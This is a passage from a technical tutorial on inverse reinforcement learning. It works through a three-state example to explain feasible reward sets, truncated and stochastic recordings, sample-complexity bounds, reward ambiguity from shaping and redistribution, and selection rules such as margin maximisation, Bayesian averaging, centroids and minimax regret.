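Take any achievable frequencies, multiply each of these inequalities by d(s, a) and add them all up. The right-hand side becomes r·d. On the left, each v(s′) ends up multiplied by the visits to s′ minus the discounted arrivals at s′, and by flow conservation this difference is p₀(s′). Therefore

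r·d ≤ Σ p₀(s)v(s).

Any valid v gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. Finding the lowest such bound and finding the occupancy frequencies with the highest return are dual linear programs, so by the duality theorem they have the same optimal value. The demonstrator is therefore optimal if and only if some valid v gives a bound equal to the demonstrator's return.

The ceiling came from adding up inequalities, each weighted by how often the demonstrator uses that action in that state. It can equal the return only if every inequality with a positive weight holds with equality. This turns optimality into a condition on each state and action:

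- if the demonstrator ever takes a in s, then v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′) = R(s);
- otherwise the left-hand side is at least R(s).

If the demonstrator visits every state, the equalities are the Bellman equations for its policy, one per state, and their only solution is that policy's value function. The remaining constraints are the Bellman inequalities. Both methods gave the same result for the demonstrator that starts in state 1 because it passes through all three states.

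The equalities fix v only in the states the demonstrator visits. In any other state, the learner can choose any valid value for v, and the lowest valid value is the highest return an agent could get from that state. The return form therefore requires the observed action to be at least as good as deviating and then acting optimally. It doesn't constrain what the demonstrator would do in states it never visits.

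Starting from state 3, for instance, the demonstrator stays put, and only v₃ = 2r₃ is fixed. Going to state 1 must not be better, so v₁ ≤ 2r₃. From state 1 an agent could stay and earn 2r₁, go to state 2 and stay there for r₁ + r₂, or come all the way back to state 3 for r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/2. None of these may exceed 2r₃, so

r₃ ≥ r₁, 2r₃ ≥ r₁ + r₂ and 3r₃ ≥ 2r₁ + r₂.

The last of these follows from the other two. The learner derived them without knowing what the demonstrator would do in states 1 and 2.

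Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove the general version for tasks of fixed length. A reward belongs to the return-based set exactly when the demonstrator's action is best in every state it reaches, for every policy that agrees with the demonstrator in those states, whatever that policy does elsewhere. The return-based set contains the Bellman set, and the two are equal when the demonstrator reaches every state. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also restricts the simple recipe for feasible rewards, with free values and penalties, to demonstrators who visit every state.

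Which form is better depends on how the reward will be used. If a new agent will start where the demonstrator started, the return form is enough, because any feasible reward makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal from there. This is not guaranteed from other starting states. For example, the rewards (2, 0, 3) are consistent with staying in state 3, but an agent that starts in state 1 under those rewards will stay there, whereas the demonstrator would have left.

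### What the starting state changes

A demonstrator's behaviour narrows down the reward more from some starting states than from others. We can compare starting states by the share of possible rewards that fit the behaviour seen from each. Suppose the learner's prior treats r₁, r₂ and r₃ as independent draws from the same normal distribution. Adding a constant to all three changes no decision, so we can subtract their average, which leaves a point in a plane. Under this prior, every direction in that plane is equally likely, so the share of rewards that fit the behaviour is the angle of the cone divided by 360°.

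| Start | Demonstrator's frequencies | Inequalities that matter | Angle | Share of directions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1/2, 1/2) | r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ and r₃ ≥ r₂ | 90° | 1/4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | r₃ ≥ r₂ and r₃ ≥ r₁ | 120° | 1/3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2) | r₃ ≥ r₁ and 2r₃ ≥ r₁ + r₂ | 150° | 5/12 |

Two of the shares are easy to check without geometry. From state 2 the behaviour shows only that state 3 has the largest of the three rewards, which has probability 1/3. From state 1 the relevant quantities are r₂ + r₃ − 2r₁ and r₃ − r₂. These are uncorrelated, so for normal draws they are independent, and both are positive with probability 1/4. From state 3 the boundary lines of the two conditions are only 30° apart, so the second condition removes 30° from the half-plane that the first leaves.

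The three sets are nested. With rewards (0, 4, 3), a demonstrator in state 3 does best to stay. Staying is worth 6, while moving to state 2, which has a higher reward, takes two steps and is worth 3 + 0 + 8/4 = 5. The same rewards cannot explain leaving state 2. The rewards (2, 0, 3) are consistent with the behaviour from states 2 and 3, but not from state 1.

The angles 90°, 120° and 150° are the same three as in the triangle. The environment looks the same from every state, so walking two steps and staying, walking one step and staying, and staying at once each have a cone that doesn't depend on the starting state. Walking further reveals more because the demonstrator passes up more alternatives on the way. A learner who can choose the starting state can use this.

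### What one recording lacks

So far the learner has known the demonstrator's frequencies exactly, but it usually has only a recording. In a deterministic environment, a long enough recording can be as informative as the frequencies. For example, if a demonstrator uses the same rule at every step, and we have seen them go from state 1, go from state 2 and stay in state 3, they will stay in state 3 from then on. *Goal completion*, a set of algorithm ideas for an agent that knows part of its reward and must infer the rest, also reduces trajectories to a partial policy, which is undefined in states the humans never visited.

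A recording that stops early is a harder case. Suppose someone walks past an office and towards a junction, where one corridor leads to the library and the other to the canteen, and the camera cuts out before they turn. Let z be the value of the office, x of the library and y of the canteen. A longer recording that ended in the library would have shown x ≥ z and x ≥ y. This one shows only that something ahead was worth passing up the office for:

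max(x, y) ≥ z.

At least one of x ≥ z and y ≥ z must hold. Each inequality defines a half-space, and the feasible set is the union of the two. Because the maximum is on the side of the observed behaviour, this set may not be convex, meaning that the average of two feasible rewards may not be feasible. A maximum on the side of the rejected alternatives would keep the set convex, since doing at least as well as the best alternative means satisfying all the inequalities at once.

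In the running example, suppose the recording ends just after the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2. Either state 2 was the destination, which requires r₂ ≥ r₁, or state 3 was, which requires r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁. The rewards (0, 2, −6) fit the recording because the demonstrator can stay in state 2. The rewards (0, −6, 8) fit because the reward in state 3 outweighs the penalty in state 2. Their average is (0, −2, 1), under which leaving state 1 is a mistake because staying is worth 0 and the best route through state 2 is worth −1 + 1/2 = −1/2.

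When a truncated recording is consistent with several corners of the polytope, the feasible set is the union of their cones, so its size is the sum of their angles. Leaving state 1 rules out the corner (2, 0, 0) and leaves the cones of 120° and 90°, which together span 210°, or 7/12 of all directions. This set is not convex, because a cone wider than 180° is convex only if it covers the whole plane. One more recorded move, from state 2 to state 3, reduces the share to 1/4. The recording can stop there without loss, because the only open question is whether the demonstrator stays in state 3 or goes round again, and going round again can never beat all three of the other patterns.

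A single linear program cannot search a non-convex set. The learner can solve a separate program for each way the behaviour might have continued, but ten unrecorded states with two actions each already give 1,024 possible continuations.

Treating the task as if it ended with the recording can exclude the true reward. Counting only the two recorded states gives frequencies of (1, 1/2, 0), and an agent that stayed in state 1 for the same two steps has (3/2, 0, 0), so the learner concludes that r₂ ≥ r₁. The rewards (1, 0, 3) violate this constraint but still explain the demonstrator's full behaviour, because the demonstrator was on its way to state 3 and the recording stopped before it got there.

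The error from cutting recordings short shrinks as they get longer, because discounting gives late rewards little weight. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the rewards after the first H steps are worth at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this bound to choose where to cut the recordings. For an error of at most 0.01, a recording needs 8 steps when γ is 0.5 and 917 steps when it is 0.99.

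Chance adds two further problems. The first is that the inequality r·d_dem ≥ r·d applies to expected visits, and a single run through a random environment is a poor estimate of those. Suppose a demonstrator turns down a guaranteed reward of 4 for an even chance of 10 or 0. This is the right choice, since the gamble is worth 5 on average, but half of all single recordings will end with 0. A learner who treats such a recording as the demonstrator's expected frequencies will infer that the outcome worth 0 is at least as good as the one worth 4.

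The other problem is that the demonstrator may have planned for situations that never arose. Suppose that going from state 1 leads to state 2 nine times in ten and otherwise to a new state 4. The demonstrator's decision to go took into account what it would do in state 4, so the value of going includes a contribution from there. If state 4 never appears in the recordings, the learner has to allow for any continuation from it, which brings back the maximum on the wrong side. Under the return form, the learner loses nothing by not seeing states the demonstrator cannot reach, but if a reachable state is missing, it doesn't know part of the demonstrator's plan.

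The learner needs 29 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing state 4 at least once, or 299 if the state appears in only 1% of runs.

### Feature expectations

Even with plenty of recordings, listing frequencies for every state soon becomes impractical. Abbeel and Ng's remedy is to write the reward as a weighted sum of k features φ, with weights w, and to record only how much of each feature a policy accumulates:

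μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

This list of k numbers is the policy's feature expectations, μ(π). It equals the sum over states of dπ(s)φ(s), so the return is w·μ(π), and the demonstrator is optimal if w·μ_dem ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π. The achievable feature expectations also form a polytope, which is a projection of the larger one, as the triangle was of the tetrahedron. With one feature per state, the feature expectations are the state frequencies.

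Different behaviours can have the same feature expectations. If the only features in the running example are "in state 1" and "not in state 1", the demonstrator and an agent that stops in state 2 both have feature expectations (1, 1), so they have the same expected return under any weights.

Abbeel and Ng needed a way to avoid comparing the demonstrator with every policy. Their algorithm builds up the list of alternatives as it goes:

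1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the running example with one feature per state, the method starts from the policy that stays in state 1. The demonstrator's frequencies minus that policy's are (−1, 1/2, 1/2), and the weights with the largest margin are proportional to this difference. Under these weights, stopping in state 2 and moving on to state 3 are equally good. If the solver returns the policy that stops in state 2, the best weights against both policies are proportional to (−1, −1, 2), with a margin of about 0.61. The demonstrator's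 behaviour is the best available under these new weights, so the solver returns it and the margin drops to zero.

The algorithm has found one reward in the demonstrator's cone, but Abbeel and Ng note that it need not be the true one. They guarantee performance instead. If two policies have feature expectations within ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε under any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so the learner can match the demonstrator's performance without identifying the true reward. It may have to mix several policies from its list, by drawing one at random before the first step and following it throughout. This guarantee doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal.

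The gain in data is large. With k features, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

trajectories for the policy to come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states doesn't appear. One of Abbeel and Ng's test environments was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 regions with one feature each, using a discount factor of 0.99. To come within 10% of the largest possible return there with 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000 trajectories. That is a lot, but it would be the same if each region had a million cells.

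### How much data the inequalities need

Estimation errors matter more when finding the rewards that explain a demonstrator's performance than when matching that performance. Estimated frequencies are usually slightly wrong, and when the true frequencies lie at a corner of the polytope, a small error can put the estimate just inside it. The exact inequalities then allow only rewards that make all policies equally good, which can't help the learner choose between policies. One remedy is to loosen each inequality slightly. If the absolute errors in the frequencies add up to at most ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then requiring r·d_est ≥ r·d − ε, where d_est is the estimated list of frequencies, keeps the true reward in the set. The same loosening can allow for a demonstrator who makes mistakes.

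Alternatively, one can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities separately and return to the Bellman form. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the policy is easier to estimate than the transition probabilities, because observing the demonstrator act once in a state shows which action it always takes there.

Komanduru and Honorio, whose margin β appeared in the previous section, worked out how many samples suffice to find one reward that makes the observed policy optimal under the true transitions. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, where each action leads to at most b different states, their bound is

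m ≥ (64/αβ²) × ((b − 1)γ + 1)²/(1 − γ)⁴ × log(4|S||A|/δ),

where α is the smallest chance of getting from the starting state to any given state in one step. The number of states seems to enter only through a logarithm. But the chances of reaching |S| different states with a given first action add up to 1, so α cannot exceed 1/|S|, and the bound really grows at least in proportion to the number of states. The discount factor matters even more. With 10 states, 4 actions, b = 2, α = β = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19 million samples for γ = 0.5 and 19 billion for γ = 0.9. If β is zero, because every fitting reward makes some alternative tie with the observed policy, no finite number is enough.

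Such a figure is an upper limit, and a cleverer method might need far fewer samples. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by the same two researchers, proves a lower limit. It constructs families of problems that are hard to tell apart and shows that, when the number of states n is large, the learner needs at least on the order of n log n trajectories to tell which problem it faces.

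Estimating the whole feasible set costs more again. In their 2023 paper Metelli and colleagues measured the error of an estimated set by its worst reward, meaning the one furthest from anything in the other set. They assumed that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and can sample the result of any action in any state. For a task with H steps, any method that gets the error below ε with probability 1 − δ needs a number of samples of order

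(H³|S||A|/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + |S|)

on some problems, or H² in place of H³ if the transitions are the same at every step. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 and 97% confidence, their exact lower bounds are about 6.8 million and 680,000.

The number of states appears twice in the formula, so for large environments the number of samples needed grows with its square. A learner interested in a single reward only has to estimate the average value of the next state under that reward. But the feasible set contains rewards of every pattern, including ones that assign +1 to some next states and −1 to others in whatever way makes an estimation error matter most. To limit the error for all of them, the learner must estimate the full distribution over next states for every action. Metelli and colleagues also showed that simply sampling every action in every state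 equally often, at every step, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

Using features does not remove the dependence on the number of states when estimating the feasible set, although it did for Abbeel and Ng's method. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proves that, even if known features describe both the rewards and the transitions, the number of observations the learner needs of the demonstrator grows in proportion to the number of states. This is because the demonstrator's policy may do anything in a state the learner hasn't checked. If the learner is told the policy, it can estimate the set with an amount of exploration that depends on the number of features and the length of the task rather than the number of states.

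### Recordings with gaps

These bounds assume that the learner can choose what to sample. Often it has only a fixed set of recordings, and some actions may never appear in them. More recordings of the same kind will not help, because the learner still can't infer where those actions lead, or what the demonstrator gave up by not taking them.

Lazzati and colleagues respond by replacing the feasible set with two others. The first contains the rewards that explain the demonstrator's behaviour for every way the untried actions might work, and the second contains those that explain it for at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can find tighter limits from the same data.

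We can see both sets in the running example by supposing that the learner doesn't know the transitions and has to rely on recordings. The demonstrator starts in state 1, goes, goes and stays, so the learner never sees what happens to an agent that stays in 1, stays in 2 or goes from 3. Perhaps staying in state 1 does exactly the same as going. In that case the demonstrator passed up nothing, and any reward at all could explain its behaviour. Or perhaps staying in state 1 leads straight to state 3, and then going to state 2 was right only if state 2 is worth as much as state 3. Recordings of someone else, who took some of the other actions, narrow the gap:

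| Recordings added to the demonstrator's | Rewards that certainly fit | Share | Rewards that might fit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | r₁ ≤ r₂ = r₃ | 0 | all | 1 |
| staying in state 1 | r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ and r₃ ≥ r₂ | 1/4 | r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ | 1/2 |
| staying in states 1 and 2 | the same | 1/4 | the same two inequalities | 1/4 |

With only the demonstrator's own recordings, the learner cannot exclude any reward, however many recordings it has. Lazzati and colleagues report a similar negative result for deterministic demonstrators in general. One recording of somebody staying in state 1 removes half of the rewards, and one of somebody staying in state 2 closes the gap, even though nobody has yet gone from state 3. The most useful addition to a good demonstration can therefore be a recording of someone doing something else, and that person doesn't need to be skilled.

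In Lazzati and colleagues' bound, the number of demonstrator trajectories the learner needs depends on how often the demonstrator reaches its rarest state-action pair, not on the desired accuracy ε, because the learner needs to see an action only once to know that the demonstrator takes it. The number of other trajectories needed grows with 1/ε², as it does for any estimate of probabilities.

Either set may contain infinitely many rewards, so their algorithm checks candidates one at a time instead of listing them all. For each candidate, it computes the highest and lowest values that every action could have given the recordings. A reward certainly fits if the demonstrator's actions are best even when the untried actions turn out as well as possible, and it might fit if they are best when the untried actions turn out as badly as possible. A more cautious version also allows for sampling error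 in the transitions that the recordings cover. It needs more data, but with high probability its inner set contains only rewards that explain the demonstrator's behaviour and its outer set contains all such rewards.

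## What the constraints leave undetermined, and how to pick a reward

Even when a learner knows the environment exactly and sees the optimal action in every state, infinitely many rewards are consistent with what it sees. Some of these rewards differ only in ways that never affect a decision. Others fit everything the demonstrator did but lead to different actions in a new situation, so the learner needs a rule for choosing between them.

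### Changes that optimal behaviour cannot reveal

The all-zero reward is the simplest one that fits, because it satisfies every Bellman inequality. Martin's lecture slides on IRL list this solution among the basic problems with the linear programming approach.

The constraints also don't determine the reward's scale or any constant added to it. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Cevher) allows multiplying the reward by any nonzero number, but the number must be positive, because a negative one turns the best action into the worst. In the running example, the rewards (1, 2, 4), (10, 20, 40) and (6, 7, 9) all explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well.

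Potential shaping is a larger family of changes. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and let the reward depend on the whole transition from s to s′. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. The proof takes two lines. Over a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms sum to

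[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For example, take the rewards (1, 2, 4) and give state 2 a potential of 4 and the other states a potential of 0. Moving from state 1 to state 2 now gives a reward of 3 instead of 1, moving on to state 3 gives −2 instead of 2, and staying in state 3 still gives 4. From state 1, the demonstrator's route has a value of 3 − 2/2 + 8/4 = 4, the same as without shaping. Someone who took the shaped rewards as the demonstrator's preferences would think it liked entering state 2 and disliked leaving it.

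Adding a constant to every reward is the special case of shaping in which all states have the same potential. In the running example, it is the only shaping possible when rewards depend only on the state. The two actions in state 1 lead to different states, so the shaping term would depend on the action unless Φ(1) = Φ(2). The actions in state 2 likewise require Φ(2) = Φ(3).

Observed behaviour constrains rewards on actions much less. The formula for every feasible reward had two free parts, a value V(s) for each state and a penalty for each action the demonstrator passed up. The value terms, V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′), are a potential shaping of the zero reward with Φ = −V. Shaping can therefore produce every part of such a reward except the penalties, and optimal behaviour reveals only which penalties are zero.

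Finally, rewards in unreachable states are unconstrained. If the running example had a fourth state that no action led to, r₄ would not affect the return of any policy starting from the other three. Observed behaviour does constrain rewards in states that the demonstrator could reach but doesn't. If the demonstrator starts in state 3 and stays there, r₁ can be as low as we like but no higher than r₃.

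### What other kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns what the learner would see with unlimited data if that reward were the true one. The learner can't tell apart two rewards that produce the same data. The paper also treats the use of the reward as a function, which might take a reward and return an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result.

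Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, which allows one further change. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Raising the reward for landing in A by 10 and lowering the reward for landing in B by 10 leaves the action's expected reward the same. They call this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
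|---|---|
| every optimal action in every state | anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| recorded runs of an optimal demonstrator | the same, plus more freedom in states it never visits |
| a policy whose mistakes follow a known pattern | potential shaping and redistribution |
| the total reward of every full run | shaping with zero potential in the starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
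| noisy comparisons between full runs | shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| noisy comparisons between parts of runs | rewards for impossible transitions |

Optimal behaviour leaves more about the reward undetermined than anything else in the table. A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. If serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and the learner knows how much rarer, it can infer how serious a mistake is from how often it occurs. The noisy comparisons are informative for the same reason. Both results require the learner's model of the mistakes to be exactly right, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly described by the standard noise model.

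### When the ambiguity matters

If the learner only needs to act well in the environment where it observed the demonstrator, the ambiguity does no harm for any kind of data in the table. For example, when the data are the optimal actions, every reward that fits them has the same optimal actions, so all of these rewards lead to equally good plans.

The all-zero reward makes every plan optimal, so it would be an exception to this if Skalse and colleagues did not assume a demonstrator that uses every optimal action. An action that such a demonstrator never takes must be strictly worse than the ones it does take, but under the zero reward no action is worse than any other. The inequalities in the previous sections only require the observed action to be at least as good as the others. The zero reward satisfies them, so a learner that uses them has to exclude it in some other way.

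The table omits one exception. If a person ranks runs without error, the learner finds out the order of the runs but not how much better one is than another. When outcomes depend on chance, the order may not be enough for planning, even in the environment the data came from. For example, knowing that someone prefers the library to the office and the office to the canteen doesn't tell us whether they would give up the office for an even chance of the library or the canteen.

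Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between the old environment and a new one, redistribution alone can give that action any expected reward in the new environment. This is because the reward for each possible next state is a separate unknown, and the old environment fixes only one weighted average of these unknowns. The new environment weights them differently, so its average can take any value.

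For example, suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and both have a true reward of 0. A reward of 100 for A and −100 for B also fits the old data, because the average is 0. If the action leads to A 60% of the time in the new environment, that reward makes it look worth 20. With rewards of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000, it would look worth 200,000.

As Skalse and colleagues say, this result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state, or on the state and the action, no redistribution is possible. The proof above never used the transition probabilities, so potential shaping also cancels in a new environment if the discount factor stays the same and the learner records the shaping as part of the reward for each transition. If the learner records it as part of the reward for an action instead, the bonus reflects where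 the action used to lead and can be wrong in the new environment.

But even rewards on states alone can disagree in a new environment. Suppose an agent in state 2 faces a single choice that the demonstrator never had. It can stay in state 2 for ever, or it can take a gamble that puts it in state 3 for ever with probability 1/4 and in state 1 for ever otherwise. The gamble is better if

r₃/4 + 3r₁/4 > r₂.

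Since scale and constants are free, we can set r₁ = 0 and r₃ = 1 unless all three rewards are equal. The demonstrator's inequalities then restrict r₂ only to values between −1 and 1, and the gamble is the right choice if r₂ is below 1/4. Under the normal prior that we used to compare starting states, the gamble is better for 49% of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and staying is better for 51%. Even after seeing the best action in every state, we can do little better than chance at deciding whether to gamble.

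### The margin rule

The oldest rule for choosing comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Of all the rewards that fit, it picks the one that makes the demonstrator's actions best by the widest total margin, minus a charge for large rewards. In the form that Cevher gives, the learner maximises

Σ [Q(s, observed action) − Q(s, best alternative)] − λ Σ |R(s)|, with both sums over all states,

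subject to the Bellman inequalities. The number λ sets the size of the charge, which is called an L1 penalty because it adds up absolute values. Rewards also need a bound, here |R(s)| ≤ 1, because otherwise the learner could make the margins as large as it liked by scaling everything up.

In the running example the margins in the three states are half of V₂ − V₁, half of V₃ − V₂ and half of V₃ − V₁. We can drop the common factor of a half, since that only changes the units of λ. The three differences then add up to 2(V₃ − V₁), or 3r₃ − r₂ − 2r₁, so the learner maximises

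3r₃ − r₂ − 2r₁ − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|).

Each reward appears in separate terms, so we can choose them one at a time. Raising r₃ from 0 to 1 gains 3 and adds a penalty of λ, so it is worthwhile while λ is below 3. Lowering r₁ to −1 gains 2 for the same penalty, and lowering r₂ to −1 gains 1. As λ grows, the rewards drop to zero in the order r₂, r₁, r₃. All the resulting lists satisfy the demonstrator's inequalities, so they are the solutions. The table also shows the value of the new choice under each solution.

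| λ | Chosen reward | Staying in 2 | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | −2 | −1 | gamble |
| 1 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | stay |
| 2 to 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | gamble |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | tie |

The rewards (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) lead to opposite decisions, and the agent loses 1 unit of reward if it acts on the wrong one. The demonstrator's behaviour gives no evidence about whether λ should be 0.9 or 1.1.

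Doubling (0, 0, 1) and subtracting 1 from each entry gives (−1, −1, 1), so these two rewards express exactly the same preferences. A learner that raises λ in search of a simpler reward therefore moves from one set of preferences to another and then back to the first. It does so because the penalty depends on where zero is. Subtracting 1 from every state's reward leaves behaviour unchanged, but a state whose reward was 0 is now penalised.

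The margin rule does have practical advantages. It is a linear program, which standard software can solve for thousands of states. It also favours wide margins, and where a margin is wide, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities are less likely to change the resulting policy. It doesn't guarantee a wide margin in every state, because it adds the margins up and a wide one can offset a tie elsewhere. For example, if the demonstrator stayed in state 1 instead of leaving, the rule would return (0, −1, 1) for any λ between 0 and 2, and under that reward leaving state 1 is just as good as staying. Rewards with few non-zero entries are also easy to interpret. Under (0, 0, 1), for instance, the only goal is to reach state 3. Such a reward is a sensible guess if we have reason to think that the demonstrator has one goal and doesn't care about anything else.

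But these reasons only support using the rule to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* classifies margin maximisation as a heuristic for this reason. A wide margin over the actions the demonstrator rejected doesn't make a reward more likely to be correct for a choice the demonstrator never faced.

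### Averaging over the rewards that fit

If many rewards fit, the learner could take all of them into account instead of picking one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by starting from a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before any observation, and updating it with Bayes' theorem:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward).

Their model of behaviour allows for mistakes, which the next section covers. If the demonstrator makes none, the posterior assigns zero probability to rewards outside the feasible set, and rewards inside it keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior.

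The learner can use the prior to encode what it knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no information, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range when only a few states are goals. They also state, without printing the proof, that when the optimal policy is fully known, the margin rule returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. They don't recommend using that reward, because a posterior over rewards often has several peaks, and the highest one may not be representative of the rest.

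They recommend the posterior mean reward. Any fixed policy's return is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected return. It also has the lowest expected regret, since the best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on what the learner chooses. Both results also hold in a new environment if the learner knows how that environment works.

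In the running example, a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 gives a posterior mean of (−5/12, −1/6, 1/2). Staying in state 2 is then worth −1/3 and the gamble −3/8, so the learner should stay, but only by a narrow margin. I think the narrow margin reflects the uncertainty well, since staying is better under about half of the rewards that fit the constraints.

Exact calculation is practical only in tiny examples. For larger ones, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward and moves there with a probability that depends on how that reward's posterior probability compares with the current one's. It keeps track of the optimal policy and recomputes it only when a move makes some other action better, which avoids much of the planning. The average of the rewards it visits approximates the posterior mean.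 On random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, this method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. The demonstrators in these tests were deliberately imperfect, so the results partly reflect the method's allowance for mistakes, not just the averaging.

The main difficulty with averaging is that the result depends on how the rewards are scaled. Take the two rewards that the margin rule left tied, (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). Under their average, (−1, −1/2, 1), the gamble and staying in state 2 are equally good. If we double the first reward before averaging, the gamble is better, and if we double the second, staying is better. Doubling a reward doesn't change the behaviour it predicts, so we can't learn from the demonstrator which of these averages is right. We have to choose a prior that fixes how large the rewards can be.

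### The centroid of the feasible set

Whether a uniform prior is neutral depends on what it is uniform over. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. This happens in the running example, where the demonstrator's policy (go, go, stay) is optimal for 1/4 of all rewards in that range, while (stay, go, stay) is optimal for only 1/12.

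The proposed remedy is to bound the values and the penalties instead of the rewards, in a way that gives every deterministic policy the same share. The learner then plans with the centroid, which is the average of all the rewards in the bounded feasible set. This is still a posterior mean, with a prior built to be even-handed between policies. (Some bound is necessary in any case, because the feasible set goes on for ever and has no average.)

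For rewards that depend on the state and the action, the centroid has a surprisingly simple formula, which we can get from the recipe. A feasible reward is the value terms minus a penalty. The bounds on the values are symmetric around zero, so the value terms average out to nothing. Every action the demonstrator passed up has the same range of possible penalties and therefore the same average penalty. After rescaling, all that remains is

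- 1 for the action the demonstrator takes in a state it visits;
- 0 for any other action in that state;
- 1/|A| for every action in a state it never visits, where |A| is the number of actions.

The learner can compute the centroid from a list of which actions the demonstrator took in which states. It doesn't need many recordings or the transition probabilities of the environment in which it watched the demonstrator. If the demonstrator visits 100 states and reaches the rarest in 1% of runs, 760 recordings, each with at least as many steps as there are states, are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95% confidence.

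In state 2, the centroid favours the gamble. Staying in state 2 earns nothing because the demonstrator didn't do so, while staying in state 3 earns 1 per step, so the gamble is worth 1/2.

The centroid rewards the agent for repeating the demonstrator's actions, not for reaching the states those actions led to. In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The new environment reversed the directions of the arrow actions, and the agent planning with the centroid tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same cells.

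This goes wrong if we swap the two actions in every state of the running example, so that "go" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it on. The demonstrator would switch actions and still leave state 1 at once to walk to state 3. An agent that plans with the centroid would choose "go" in state 1 forever, because that earns 1 on every step and no plan can earn more.

The averaging is correct, but a prior that treats all policies equally ignores what we know about people. If rewards can depend on actions in any way, then liking to press the button marked "go" explains a person's behaviour as well as wanting to be in state 3. Most of us don't believe these explanations are equally good, and a learner that assumed rewards depend only on states would not consider the first.

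I am also not sure that treating policies equally is the right idea of neutrality. The bounds depend on the environment, so the learner would hold different prior beliefs about the same person depending on where it watched them. A prior that treats policies equally in one environment may not do so in another. The proposal's defence is that its prior is a mathematical tool for choosing a policy and doesn't describe where rewards come from. That seems fair, but it also means the average is only as meaningful as the set it is taken over.

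### The safest choice in the worst case

A learner with no trustworthy prior can avoid averaging altogether. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does least badly under the least favourable reward in the feasible set. When the learner has to choose a policy, this means minimising the largest possible regret:

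choose π to minimise max over feasible r of [best return under r − return of π under r].

In the running example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst case for staying in state 2 is the reward (0, −1, 1). Staying is then worth −2 and the gamble is worth 1/2, so the regret is 2.5. The worst case for the gamble is (−1, 1, 1), where staying is worth 2 and the gamble is worth −1, so the regret is 3. If the learner must choose one, it should stay. It can do better by taking the gamble with probability 5/11 and staying otherwise, which limits the expected regret to 15/11, or about 1.36, whichever reward is true.

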